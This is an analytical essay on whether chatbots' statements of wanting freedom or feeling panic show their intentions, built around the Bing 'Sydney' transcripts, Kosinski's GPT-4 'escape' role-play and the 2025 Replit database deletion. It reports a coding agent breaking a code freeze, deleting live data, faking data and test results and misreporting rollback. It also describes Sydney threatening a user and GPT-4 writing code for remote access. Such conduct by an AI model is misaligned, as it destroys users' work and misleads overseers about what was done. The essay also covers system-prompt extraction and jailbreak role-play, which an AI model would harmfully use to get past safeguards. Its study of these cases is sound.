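# What Chatbots' Statements of Wanting Freedom or Feeling Panic Show About Their Intentions

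## How chatbots come to say "I want" and when it counts as evidence

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text. They routinely write about themselves in the first person, and sometimes the result sounds like a confession. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine wrote "I want to be free" in a conversation published in full in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). A month later, Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, offered to help OpenAI's model GPT-4 escape. The model replied "That's a great idea" and wrote code for the purpose, according to *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023). Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) from the company Replit deleted a user's live database and, when questioned, wrote that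 it had panicked.

Many readers took these lines as evidence of what the systems wanted. How much can we learn from such a sentence about how a system is disposed to act? The answer does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps. The input contains the developer's instructions, everything the user has typed and everything the model has produced so far, so one gloomy sentence early in a conversation affects the probabilities of later tokens. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Changing or reordering a few words of the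 prompt can also change the answer, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast collection of web pages, books and code, often trillions of tokens, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens u₀ to uₙ, training maximises

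L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see and Θ stands for its internal numbers. The formula rewards a good guess about the next token, whoever is supposed to be speaking and whether or not the sentence is true. The collection contains diaries and apologies, and a good many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

After pre-training, a model continues documents. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues in which an assistant answers a user's questions well. Then they usually show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of reply that people prefer. These people see only the two replies, not the model's internal state, so this step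 by itself does nothing to tie the words "I want" to a goal.

Šekrst traced how much of chatbots' first-person language comes from this stage, using small models with public training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a pre-training collection compiled before chatbot transcripts were common. It appears about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to train a model called OLMo 2. Under 2% of OLMo 2's sampled texts contained an AI speaking of itself in the first person before it was trained on those dialogues, compared with 31% afterwards.

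A language model still continues text after it has been trained as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as if it were part of a programming file, with brackets and version numbers. Marks and colleagues hold that the "I" in an ordinary chat refers to the Assistant, a trained character whose lines the model writes.

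So the same loop produces the wish for freedom, the apology for the database and a short story written on request. When Šekrst had the finished OLMo 2 write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. A reader who treats the model's diary as plausible text rather than a record of its day, but treats "I want to be free" as a disclosure, needs a reason for the difference other than the sentence's fluency or warmth.

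### Four claims that one sentence can seem to support

A *first-person statement* is text in which a model says "I" and ascribes to itself a wish, feeling, plan or motive. It becomes a *self-report* when someone uses it as a measurement of the model, much as a doctor uses a patient's description of pain. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical ratings of their own states, holds that an informative self-report should track the particular state being rated rather than similar states, and should concern the model rather than, say, the user.

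*Elicitation* means the questions, instructions and earlier conversation that draw a statement out. It can greatly change what a model says. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 runs. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. Asking for one word and no hedging produced nine yeses. The model was the same each time, so at most one of the answers, yes or no, can be true of it. The subject of the question hardly matters to this point.

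A *disposition*, which researchers often call a "propensity", is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations, whether or not anyone puts it into words. *Intent* is narrower. It is a goal that guides the choice of actions, so the actions change when they would no longer serve that goal.

The weakest claim that the sentence "I want to escape" could support is that the chatbot is capable of writing it. One transcript is enough to establish that.

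The stronger claim that a chatbot tends to write such statements requires counting them across many conversations, including plenty that nobody steered. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers treasured such moments but did not work out how often a fitting combination would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. A user who spends an hour asking a chatbot about its secret desires may also be cueing its answers without noticing.

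A still stronger claim is that the system tends to act in line with what it says. Testing this requires giving the system the means and opportunity to act, then watching what it does. Summerfield and colleagues use shutdown to distinguish this tendency from ability. A system might try to prevent shutdown without knowing the right commands, or it might prevent shutdown perfectly when told to but never try otherwise. Asking a system about its behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves barely correspond to their measured behaviour, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises "what would you do" questions because the answers have no consequences.

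Researchers can measure a system's disposition without asking it to describe itself. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system that may be biased towards the colour red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias towards red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias is. Varying the amounts therefore shows how strong the bias is from the system's choices alone.

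The strongest claim is that a goal guides what the system does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money, while the destruction of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

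The same test works on software. Suppose an agent working on a slow server shuts down a monitoring program. We could then switch the monitor off beforehand and run the task again. If the agent now closes other programs instead, it probably shut down the monitor only to gain speed. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition of intention based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences when the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it keeps choosing the best action as circumstances change. Language models are much less consistent than that, so in practice the test would need many runs.

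A system can also intend something in this sense without longing for it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off because it has not yet fetched the coffee. It intends to stay on as a means of fetching the coffee, without any wish for freedom. A system could be dangerous in this way without ever expressing distress or a desire to be free.

### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

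Evidence for a disposition is anything more probable if the disposition exists than if it does not. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(statement if the disposition exists) / P(statement if it does not)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the disposition by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies the rule in logarithmic form to reports about coloured chips drawn from urns. In that form, a report from someone who is right exactly half the time adds zero to the log odds.

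Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 1% chance that some chatbot is disposed to escape human control. All the numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. A "run" is one fresh conversation.

| What the reader sees | Share of runs if the disposition exists | Share of runs if it does not | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to escape", after the user asks for it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.05% |
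| "I want to escape", unasked | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 34% |
| The same line unasked, where a system with the goal would mostly hide it | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 2% |
| No such line in an unsteered conversation | 95% | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.95% |

If the chatbot wrote the line on request, the probability that it has the disposition is 0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90), or 0.0095 / 0.9005, which is about 1.05%. That is barely above the initial 1%, because a chatbot without the disposition would write the line on request almost as often. An unprompted line is far rarer and more informative. Marks and colleagues make the same contrast about code, where a model that writes insecure code on request is being helpful, but one that does so unprompted has given evidence of malice.

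In most of the famous transcripts, the user came close to asking for the statement. Roose asked the chatbot to describe its hidden "shadow self" and to be as unfiltered as possible, and Kosinski set up a role-play about a person trapped inside a machine.

The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. A single transcript proves that a system can write the sentence, because the ratio's denominator, the probability of seeing the transcript if the claim were false, is zero. The same transcript may be only weak evidence that a goal guides the system's actions, with a ratio barely above 1. Much of the disagreement over these cases seems to arise because one side is defending the claim about capability while the other is attacking the claim about intent.

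In real cases nobody can look these rates up, and people tend to forget the bottom one. Control conditions are one way to estimate it. Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model, told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, wavers between the two. They suggest a harmless comparison in which a model is told to recommend dessert A and then learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers just as much, the wavering is little evidence of a drive to survive.

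Selection can undermine even an unprompted line as evidence. At a rate of 0.1%, a chatbot with no disposition to escape would still produce about ten such lines in 10,000 conversations. The chance of at least one is above 99.99%, and somebody will post it. A reader who sees only the screenshot should therefore treat it as something that would have turned up whether or not the chatbot had that disposition. The 34% figure applies to someone who picked a conversation at random, found the line in it, and had started with a 1% probability that the chatbot had the disposition. Starting from one in 10,000, the same ratio of 50 raises the probability to only about 0.5%.

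Šekrst sets a stricter condition, under which a self-report counts as testimony about a state only if the state helped to produce it. We can check this by asking whether the report would have differed if the state had been different and the prompt the same. If it would have been the same either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence of the state. Similarly, a tape recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, even if the words happen to be true.

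The ratio can be above 1 even when a statement isn't testimony. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also expressed a desire to harm people. The same training produced both the insecure code and the statements, so the statements would have been a fair reason to check the code even if they were worthless as introspection.

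The same reasoning applies to reassuring statements. A chatbot trained to write that it has no desires will write that whether or not it has something that works like one, so Šekrst gives trained denials no more weight than trained affirmations. The absence of any talk of escape is also weak evidence. In the invented example, one conversation without it lowers the reader's estimate from 1% to 0.95%, and the estimate hardly changes if a system with the goal would hide it.

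## The transcripts of Bing's "Sydney" and GPT-4's "escape plan"

In early February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and opened it to a limited group of testers. "Sydney" was Microsoft's codename for an earlier version of the chat feature. Within about ten days, testers had posted conversations in which the chatbot argued with them, threatened them and declared its love. Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published the full transcript of the best-known conversation, including typos, so readers can check what came before each line. The order matters a good deal.

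### How Roose's conversation reached "I want to be free"

Roose sent 61 messages over about two hours on the evening of 14 February. He began by asking about the chatbot's name, codename and instructions. The chatbot declined to show its rules and wrote that it felt good about them. When he asked whether it wished it could change any of them, it wrote that it did not, because it trusted the Bing team.

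He then asked what new ability it would like, and it chose seeing images and videos. When he asked what stressed it out, it said that not much did, but since the question called for an answer, it named users who make harmful requests. When he asked for an example, it told him about a user who had requested a joke "that can hurt a group of people".

That anecdote was probably made up. A few days earlier, a student named Marvin von Hagen had got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reprinted in *Bing*. One rule was that Sydney should decline requests for jokes "that can hurt a group of people", the same words used in the anecdote. The chatbot also had no record of earlier conversations. In an exchange that Willison quotes, it told another tester that it stored all of them, then produced a blank when the tester asked to see the last one. A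 model whose input contains a rule about hurtful jokes and a question about bad experiences can easily make up an experience that fits both. Pringle (2023) reported in Fortune, in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, that the chatbot had "revealed" that people were asking it for such jokes.

In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds what they repress. He wrote that everyone has one and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot summarised some search results about Jung, then said that it was "just a chat mode" and didn't know whether it had a shadow self. It added that maybe it did, and that this might be the part of it that wanted to see images or wished it could change the rules. Both ideas came from Roose's earlier questions, and the chatbot had answered the one about rules with a plain no.

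In his next message, Roose offered the same two wishes as things a shadow self might want, and asked the chatbot to tap into the feeling and be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot agreed, asked him not to judge it and warned that "this is not the real me". It then wrote the condition "If I have a shadow self" before listing wishes to be free, be powerful, be alive, break the rules and escape the chatbox.

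So the chatbot wrote the famous line in response to a request for it. The line was part of a hypothetical and followed a disclaimer, and nine messages earlier the chatbot had denied wanting to change any rule. Roose keeps the "if" when he quotes the speech in his column but leaves out the disclaimer, and in his opening summary he reports that the chatbot said outright that it wanted to break its rules and become human. Pringle reported that the bot asked not to be judged "before revealing it wants to be free", but in the transcript the disclaimer comes right after the bot asks not to be judged.

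The disclaimer is no better evidence of what was going on inside the model than the stated wish for freedom. But a reader who believes the chatbot wanted freedom because it said so has to explain why they discount the disclaimer.

Roose then praised the chatbot's honesty, asked it to stay in its shadow self, and asked what destructive acts might satisfy it. It wrote a list, which a safety filter deleted. When he rephrased the question as purely hypothetical, it listed hacking, scams and misinformation, and that list stayed on the screen. He asked for something darker, and the filter deleted that answer too. When he pressed on, the chatbot wrote that it wanted to talk about its "real self" instead, then called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to leave it alone.

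These are also first-person statements of a want, and the chatbot made them while Roose was pushing in the opposite direction. He had prompted the wish to drop the subject much less than the wish for freedom. Pringle's headline includes the wishes to be alive and to "escape the chatbox", but not the wish to drop the subject.

Later Roose asked who had built the chatbot. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in cryptography textbooks. When he asked for surnames, it added Smith, Jones and Lee, along with a story about Alice ruining a cake by using salt instead of sugar. When he said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that these weren't their real names and that they hid their identities from it. Roose said this seemed unfair. The chatbot agreed, and wrote that its makers were using it and lying to it. Its complaint was about three people who almost certainly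 do not exist. This was one of the few parts of the chatbot's account of itself that Roose could check, and the chatbot changed its story when he did.

### The declarations of love

The chatbot's declaration of love is different, because Roose did not ask for it. He writes that it came "out of nowhere", which is a slight exaggeration. By then he had asked the chatbot to be friends, taken its side against its makers, and told it that he trusted and liked it. When it asked whether it could tell him a secret, he encouraged it. In reply to his forty-fourth message, it wrote that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. Still, nothing he had written suggested romance, and the secret could have been almost anything.

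He then tried to get away from the subject by announcing a new topic, asking for another, saying that he was married, then that he was happily married, and proposing films and then programming languages. Each of the next fourteen replies returned to love or to being with him. The reply about programming covered Python, C++ and Java, then turned to the language of love.

Roose's request for help buying a rake did change the subject. The chatbot searched the web and wrote several dull paragraphs about handles and tines. Roose thanked it, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He said no, but that he had the feeling it did. In its next reply, the chatbot told him again that it loved him. His remark was a cue of sorts, so even this return to the subject was not quite spontaneous.

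Sydney's courting of a user who was trying to talk about C++ is much better evidence of how the system tended to behave in long conversations than the shadow-self speech is. Few chatbots would do this, so it better distinguishes a system with that tendency from one without it. The courting also continued across quite different questions, which makes the conversation a crude version of a test that varies the questions on purpose.

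*Sydney (Microsoft)*, an encyclopaedia article, records that another tester, The Verge editor Nathan Edwards, had a similar exchange on 15 February. The chatbot told him that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with the developer and then committed murder. The murder was fictional, which suggests that the claim of love shouldn't be taken literally either.

But the fourteen consecutive replies are not independent evidence, because each became part of the input for the next, and one declaration of love made another more likely. Nor does persistence establish a desire, since verbal habits that nobody would call desires also persisted through the changes of subject. Nearly every reply in this stretch ends by asking whether Roose believes, trusts and likes the chatbot. The chatbot also kept chaining sentences with "because", saying that Python is easy because it is simple, simple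 because it is elegant, and elegant "because it is me".

If the chatbot had a goal of being loved, it would probably have behaved somewhat differently. Someone who wanted to be loved, and could see that their declarations were driving the other person away, would eventually try another approach. The chatbot did adapt its claims to what Roose told it. When he described a lovely Valentine's dinner, it insisted the dinner had been boring. But it kept the same approach even after he called the situation weird and uncomfortable and accused it of manipulating him. A hopeless suitor might do that too, so this is only mild evidence against a goal. The chatbot's abrupt switch from courtship to a shopping guide is slightly stronger evidence.

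Someone with access to the model could have learned a lot in an afternoon. They could have restarted the conversation a hundred times from just before Sydney revealed its secret and counted how often the secret was about love. They could have held an equally long conversation about garden tools, with no talk of hidden selves, to see whether Sydney still declared its love. Most usefully, they could have deleted the declarations from the history and let the conversation continue. If Sydney had declared its love again, the model would have had a tendency to do so that did not depend on copying its own earlier lines. One would still have to show that a goal was behind that tendency.

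### The threats to von Hagen and Thompson's attempts to reproduce them

Von Hagen, aged 23, had got the instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer, and he posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. The chatbot could search the web, so it found what he had done.

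In the exchange that Willison reprinted, von Hagen asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot called him a potential threat, said its rules were more important, and promised not to harm him "unless you harm me first", a phrase Willison used in his headline.

The rest of the sentence adds a second exception, for users who request harmful content, and lists what the chatbot will do "in that case": perform the task with a disclaimer, summarise the search results in a harmless way, or do a similar but harmless task. The full sentence is therefore largely a threat to attach a disclaimer. All of this comes almost word for word from the safety rules in the leaked instructions. The chatbot also wrote that it would report von Hagen to the authorities if he hacked it again, but the same instructions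 limit its action to the chat box.

The question had offered two answers, one of them hostile. Tangermann describes a similar exchange in *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*. Von Hagen asked whether his survival was more important than the chatbot's, and it replied that it "would probably choose my own", but picking between the two answers at random would produce an equally quotable one half the time.

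The wording of the questions may not fully explain the replies, though. In TIME's version, von Hagen is a potential threat to the chatbot's "integrity and confidentiality", and in Willison's, to its "integrity and safety". In The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he is a threat to its "security and privacy". He had evidently asked similar questions more than once, and the suspicion came up each time. We don't know how many friendlier replies he didn't post, but the chatbot does seem to have tended to treat him as an attacker once it had found his posts.

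Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, unintentionally ran something close to a control for this. He asked the chatbot about von Hagen as a third party, without making it choose between him and its rules. It called von Hagen friendly and intelligent and said he had no malicious intent. It wrote that if he did harm it, it would try to understand why and would not retaliate. This was the opposite of its earlier verdict, though the student and his posts were the same. There are therefore two answers to what Bing "really" thought of von Hagen, and the hostile one is famous mainly because it is more interesting.

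Thompson had been trying to reproduce the alarming exchanges that other people were posting. Reusing their prompts never seemed to work, he wrote in Stratechery, perhaps because Bing was learning or because Microsoft was updating it. At first the chatbot said it would not want to retaliate even if it had no rules. He told it to pretend that the rules did not apply, and it wrote several paragraphs about revenge, which vanished before he could take a screenshot. He argued with it for several rounds, but it refused to write them again.

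In a new session, Thompson sympathised with the chatbot and asked how an AI that was its opposite would teach a lesson to Kevin Liu, another user who had exposed the codename. The chatbot said that this AI, which came to be called "Venom", would insult Liu or hack him back, but it kept adding that this would not be nice. Other characters followed, including "Riley", who told Thompson that Sydney felt constrained by her rules and that Riley had much more freedom.

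Riley's remark was one invented character describing another, though it sounds like a prisoner's complaint when read alone. It came from a session of about two hours in which Thompson was looking for characters. He compared the experience to a video game in which the player has to learn how to unlock Sydney. He also found that a web search tended to turn Sydney back into Bing, as Roose's question about a rake did. He thought this was because the most recent answer most influenced the next one.

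Some of the hostility took less effort to elicit. Willison reprints a conversation that began when a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, told the user "You have not been a good user", and demanded an apology.

Fortune (2023) reported an earlier case. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature named Sydney in India. Willison (2023) points out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the post appeared a week before ChatGPT came out.

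The date makes it hard to explain everything by testers copying each other in February, or by the chatbot reading negative coverage of itself. The best-supported claim about Sydney is probably that it tended to be quarrelsome, since several users got quarrelsome replies months apart, after different opening questions. But this is evidence about what the chatbot wrote, and an argument over the date of a film is very little evidence of any goal behind it.

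### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on conversation length

On 15 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that did not match its "designed tone". The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the conversation's length and range might have contributed.

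Two days later, in a second post of the same name, Microsoft announced that it was limiting conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. Under the five-turn limit, Roose's conversation would have ended with the chatbot refusing to show him its rules.

Microsoft's account fits Roose's case well. "I want to be free" came in reply to his sixteenth message, and by the company's figures, only about 1% of conversations ran as long as his. Length could have such an effect in several ways, including a drift away from the Assistant persona. Willison suggested that the original instructions might no longer have been within the text that the model could take in.

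The transcript gives some reason to doubt that last idea. In the same message as its first declaration of love, the chatbot described Bing's replies as "informative, visual, logical and actionable". Those four adjectives appear in that order in the leaked instructions, but not earlier in the conversation. The model either still had the instructions in its context or had memorized them in training, so the rules were available to it when it wrote the message.

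Conversation length doesn't explain the threat to von Hagen either. The reply that Willison reprinted opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked instructions reserve for the beginning of a conversation. It was therefore probably the first reply of its session, and a five-turn limit would not have prevented it. The limits also coincided with another change, since Willison found that Bing now refused to answer questions about itself. If the strange replies became rarer afterwards, outsiders could not tell which change was responsible.

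They also had no way to tell how common such replies had been. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, which raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day, states that the company had imposed them because of "a handful of cases" and would not typically find such long sessions in internal testing. A Microsoft spokesman told The Washington Post that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, which leaves one in ten with 15 or more. Microsoft presumably had the logs to work out in what share of those longer conversations the chatbot declared its love or threatened someone, but none of its three posts gives the figure. The company kept raising the limits, which later reached 15 turns per session and 150 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

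### Kosinski's thread about GPT-4

Kosinski posted his thread on Twitter on 17 March 2023. He began by saying he worried that people would not be able to contain AI for much longer. He had asked GPT-4 whether it needed help escaping. It asked him for its own documentation and wrote working code for him to run on his computer, which would let it use the machine "for its own purposes".

Fox News quoted most of the thread. The plan took about 30 minutes of chat, and Kosinski noted in brackets that he had made some suggestions. The first version of the code failed, the model corrected it, and he then just followed its instructions. A new instance of the model would have no record of the conversation, so the code included a message explaining the situation and how to use the backdoor. Kosinski then reconnected to the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs exchange text with the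 model. It tried to run a Google search for how a person trapped inside a computer could return to the real world, and Kosinski stopped there. He also reported that OpenAI had guardrails in place, based on the model's statement that it could not bypass security filters.

The model kept running on OpenAI's servers throughout. The program Kosinski had set up on his computer exchanged text with it, which was closer to remote control than to an escape.

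The press still described it as an escape attempt. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has an 'escape' plan and wants to become human* said the chatbot had "revealed its ambitions". Kosinski's posts, as Fox News quoted them, contain no wish to become human, and the idea seems to come from the search query. Republic World's *GPT-4 was asked if it needs help to 'escape'* focused on the professor's shock and reported what GPT-4 "wanted" to run, a verb Kosinski had also used. Fox News was more careful, using "allegedly" in its first sentence and mentioning Kosinski's suggestions.

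Tom's Guide printed the most telling detail but treated it as unnerving. The message to the new instance began with the statement that the instance was a person trapped in a computer, pretending to be an AI language model. Tom's Guide added that the exact prompts were unknown.

On 5 April, Gilson, writing for Stanford's business school, reported the premise that had been left out. Before offering to help the model escape, Kosinski had told it to play a person trapped inside a machine and pretending to be an AI language model.

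This explains the search. A person trapped in a computer might well look up how to get back to the real world, but a language model has no earlier life outside to return to. If one did want to get away from its developer, it would need a server to run on and a copy of its own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a search for the way home would supply neither. The words "person", "trapped" and "return" in the query fit the role that Kosinski had assigned, which was passed on in the message to the new instance.

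Kosinski did not dispute this reading. "I don't claim that it has goals," he told Gilson, and he did not claim that it wanted to escape either. He said the model was "great at role-playing" and at writing stories and code, which is a much weaker claim than "for its own purposes". The first post had drawn more than 15 million views in three days, according to Fox News, and more than 18 million by the time Gilson wrote, so the clarification almost certainly reached fewer people.

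Kosinski was struck by how quickly the model began to guide the interaction, although the idea of an escape was his. This may reflect the scene more than the model. In a story about a prisoner and a willing rescuer, the prisoner naturally gives the instructions, since the rescuer keeps asking what to do next.

Two journalists tried to get a similar response and failed. The model told Tom's Guide that it had no capacity to desire anything. When Gilson asked it to play the trapped human, it apologised and declined. He suspected that OpenAI had noticed the thread, so the model may have changed by then. These denials deserve no more trust than the plan did. Fox News also reported that the chatbot had told a former congressman that Kosinski's claims were "highly unlikely". Taking reassurance from that answer repeats the mistake of treating the plan as evidence of what the model intends.

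### Why the role-play could still be a reason to worry

Even if all of this is true, the code is still a reason to worry. Kosinski's program worked, and a computer runs a program the same way whether its author meant it, was playing a part or was picking tokens at random. If a model playing a prisoner can write code that gives it the use of someone's computer, that computer is at risk even though the prisoner is made up. As Gilson put it, the model might wreak havoc because "it doesn't know any better". A user who has been drawn into the story may also run code they would otherwise have questioned.

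Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, made a similar argument about Sydney, which he called a "warning shot" in an interview with TIME. He said that a system with access to the internet was threatening its users and clearly wasn't doing what its makers wanted, and that later systems would be better at manipulating people and making plans. His argument does not depend on whether Sydney meant its threats. Microsoft had not designed the chatbot to court a columnist, and the company's chief technology officer could not explain why it had done so. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk for the time being, because Bing could do so little. But Bing was limited by the tools it had in February 2023, and Microsoft could easily add more.

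This is a good argument about capability and control. It doesn't show that GPT-4 would have written an escape plan without Kosinski's premise, or that it would have done anything with the access it gained. Someone who plainly asked for a program that sends text to a model and runs the commands it returns might well have got an equally good one without the escape story. If so, the story added little to the danger, though it drew a much larger audience.

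### What is missing from the published conversations

Trying that plain request would have been a control, and Kosinski's thread doesn't have one. The other cases have gaps of their own.

| Conversation | Prompt | Repeated runs | Control prompt | Act outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, February 2023 | All his messages; Microsoft's instructions only through a leak | None | None | Web searches |
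| Von Hagen, February 2023 | His question in one exchange; the same leaked instructions | Several, number unknown | Thompson's neutral question, by accident | Web searches |
| Thompson, February 2023 | Selected exchanges from about two hours | Other users' prompts, without success | None planned, but denials came before he asked it to pretend | Web searches |
| Kosinski, March 2023 | Excerpts; the role-play emerged in April | None by him; two journalists failed with other wording | None | An attempted web search, through code that he ran himself |

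The last column matters most for any claim about intent. Bing had one way to reach beyond the conversation, which was to search the web. In its two hours with Roose, it visibly searched for Jung's theory and for rakes, both times because his question called for it. These searches are only weak evidence against a wish to escape, because a search engine offers few ways out, but they are the only behaviour in that transcript that can be compared with what Bing said.

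Outsiders could not easily have filled these gaps later. Microsoft updated the service several times in its first days, according to The Washington Post, so two testers who typed the same words a few days apart may have been talking to different systems.

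## Coding agents that deleted data and said they panicked

A coding agent runs the code it writes, whereas Bing's chatbot could only search the web and Kosinski had to run GPT-4's code himself. The agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The commands usually leave a record, so a reader can compare what an agent did with what it later wrote about it.

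When a user asks an agent why it ran a command, the model generates the answer the same way it generates any other reply, from an input that now includes the commands and their results. The answer may well be right, but the user could often have worked it out by reading the same text carefully.

A *production database* holds the live data that a business depends on, and careful teams let developers experiment only on a separate copy. A *code freeze* is a period when nobody may change the software, and companies often enforce it by withdrawing people's permission to make changes. In the best-known case of an agent deleting data, there was no separate copy, and the freeze was only an instruction to the agent.

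### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent about twelve days trying to build a commercial app on Replit by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in plain language and letting an agent write it. He posted about the trial on X as he went. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

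TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his first serious complaint to the same day, Day 8 of the trial. He wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that it had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he also had the agent write an apology email that day. He thought the email contained lies or half-truths, and he had started calling the agent "Replie".

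On Day 9, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in "but now the database appears empty", and that something must have cleared the data since. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes this message and several that followed. Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database between sessions. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted "our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze".

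The agent agreed that it had deleted the data. It wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push` "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It added that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool that brings a database's structure into line with the program's code, had reported "No changes detected". It wrote that it had destroyed all the production data, which it put at 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies, and had broken a written instruction not to make further changes without permission. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its behaviour, it answered 95 out of 100. When he pressed it on why this had happened, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

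The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

The next day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. He promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and to add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code. Replit's current guide describes the two kinds of database as separate. Lemkin, meanwhile, had gone back to using the agent. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a service. He added that seconds later, in their first exchange of the day, the agent had broken the freeze again.

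### What supports each claim about the Replit agent

The evidence differs greatly between the parts of the single story the press told, in which an agent panicked, destroyed a database and lied to hide it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The live records disappeared | Lemkin found them missing, and the rollback brought them back |
| The agent deleted them | The agent's messages and Masad's acknowledgement |
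| The agent broke the freeze | The written directive, the command it reported running, and Lemkin's report of another breach on 20 July |
| The agent was wrong about rollback | The rollback worked |
| The agent invented data and test results | Lemkin's posts, which he began before he found the database empty |
| The agent covered up the deletion | Inference by Lemkin and the press |
| The agent panicked | The agent's own words |

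Even the second claim is uncertain. The agent wrote that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. If the database was empty, the command did not empty it. It may only have appeared empty because a query had failed or been run in the wrong place, and the command then deleted the data. But Drizzle had reported no changes to make, and in that case a push normally alters nothing.

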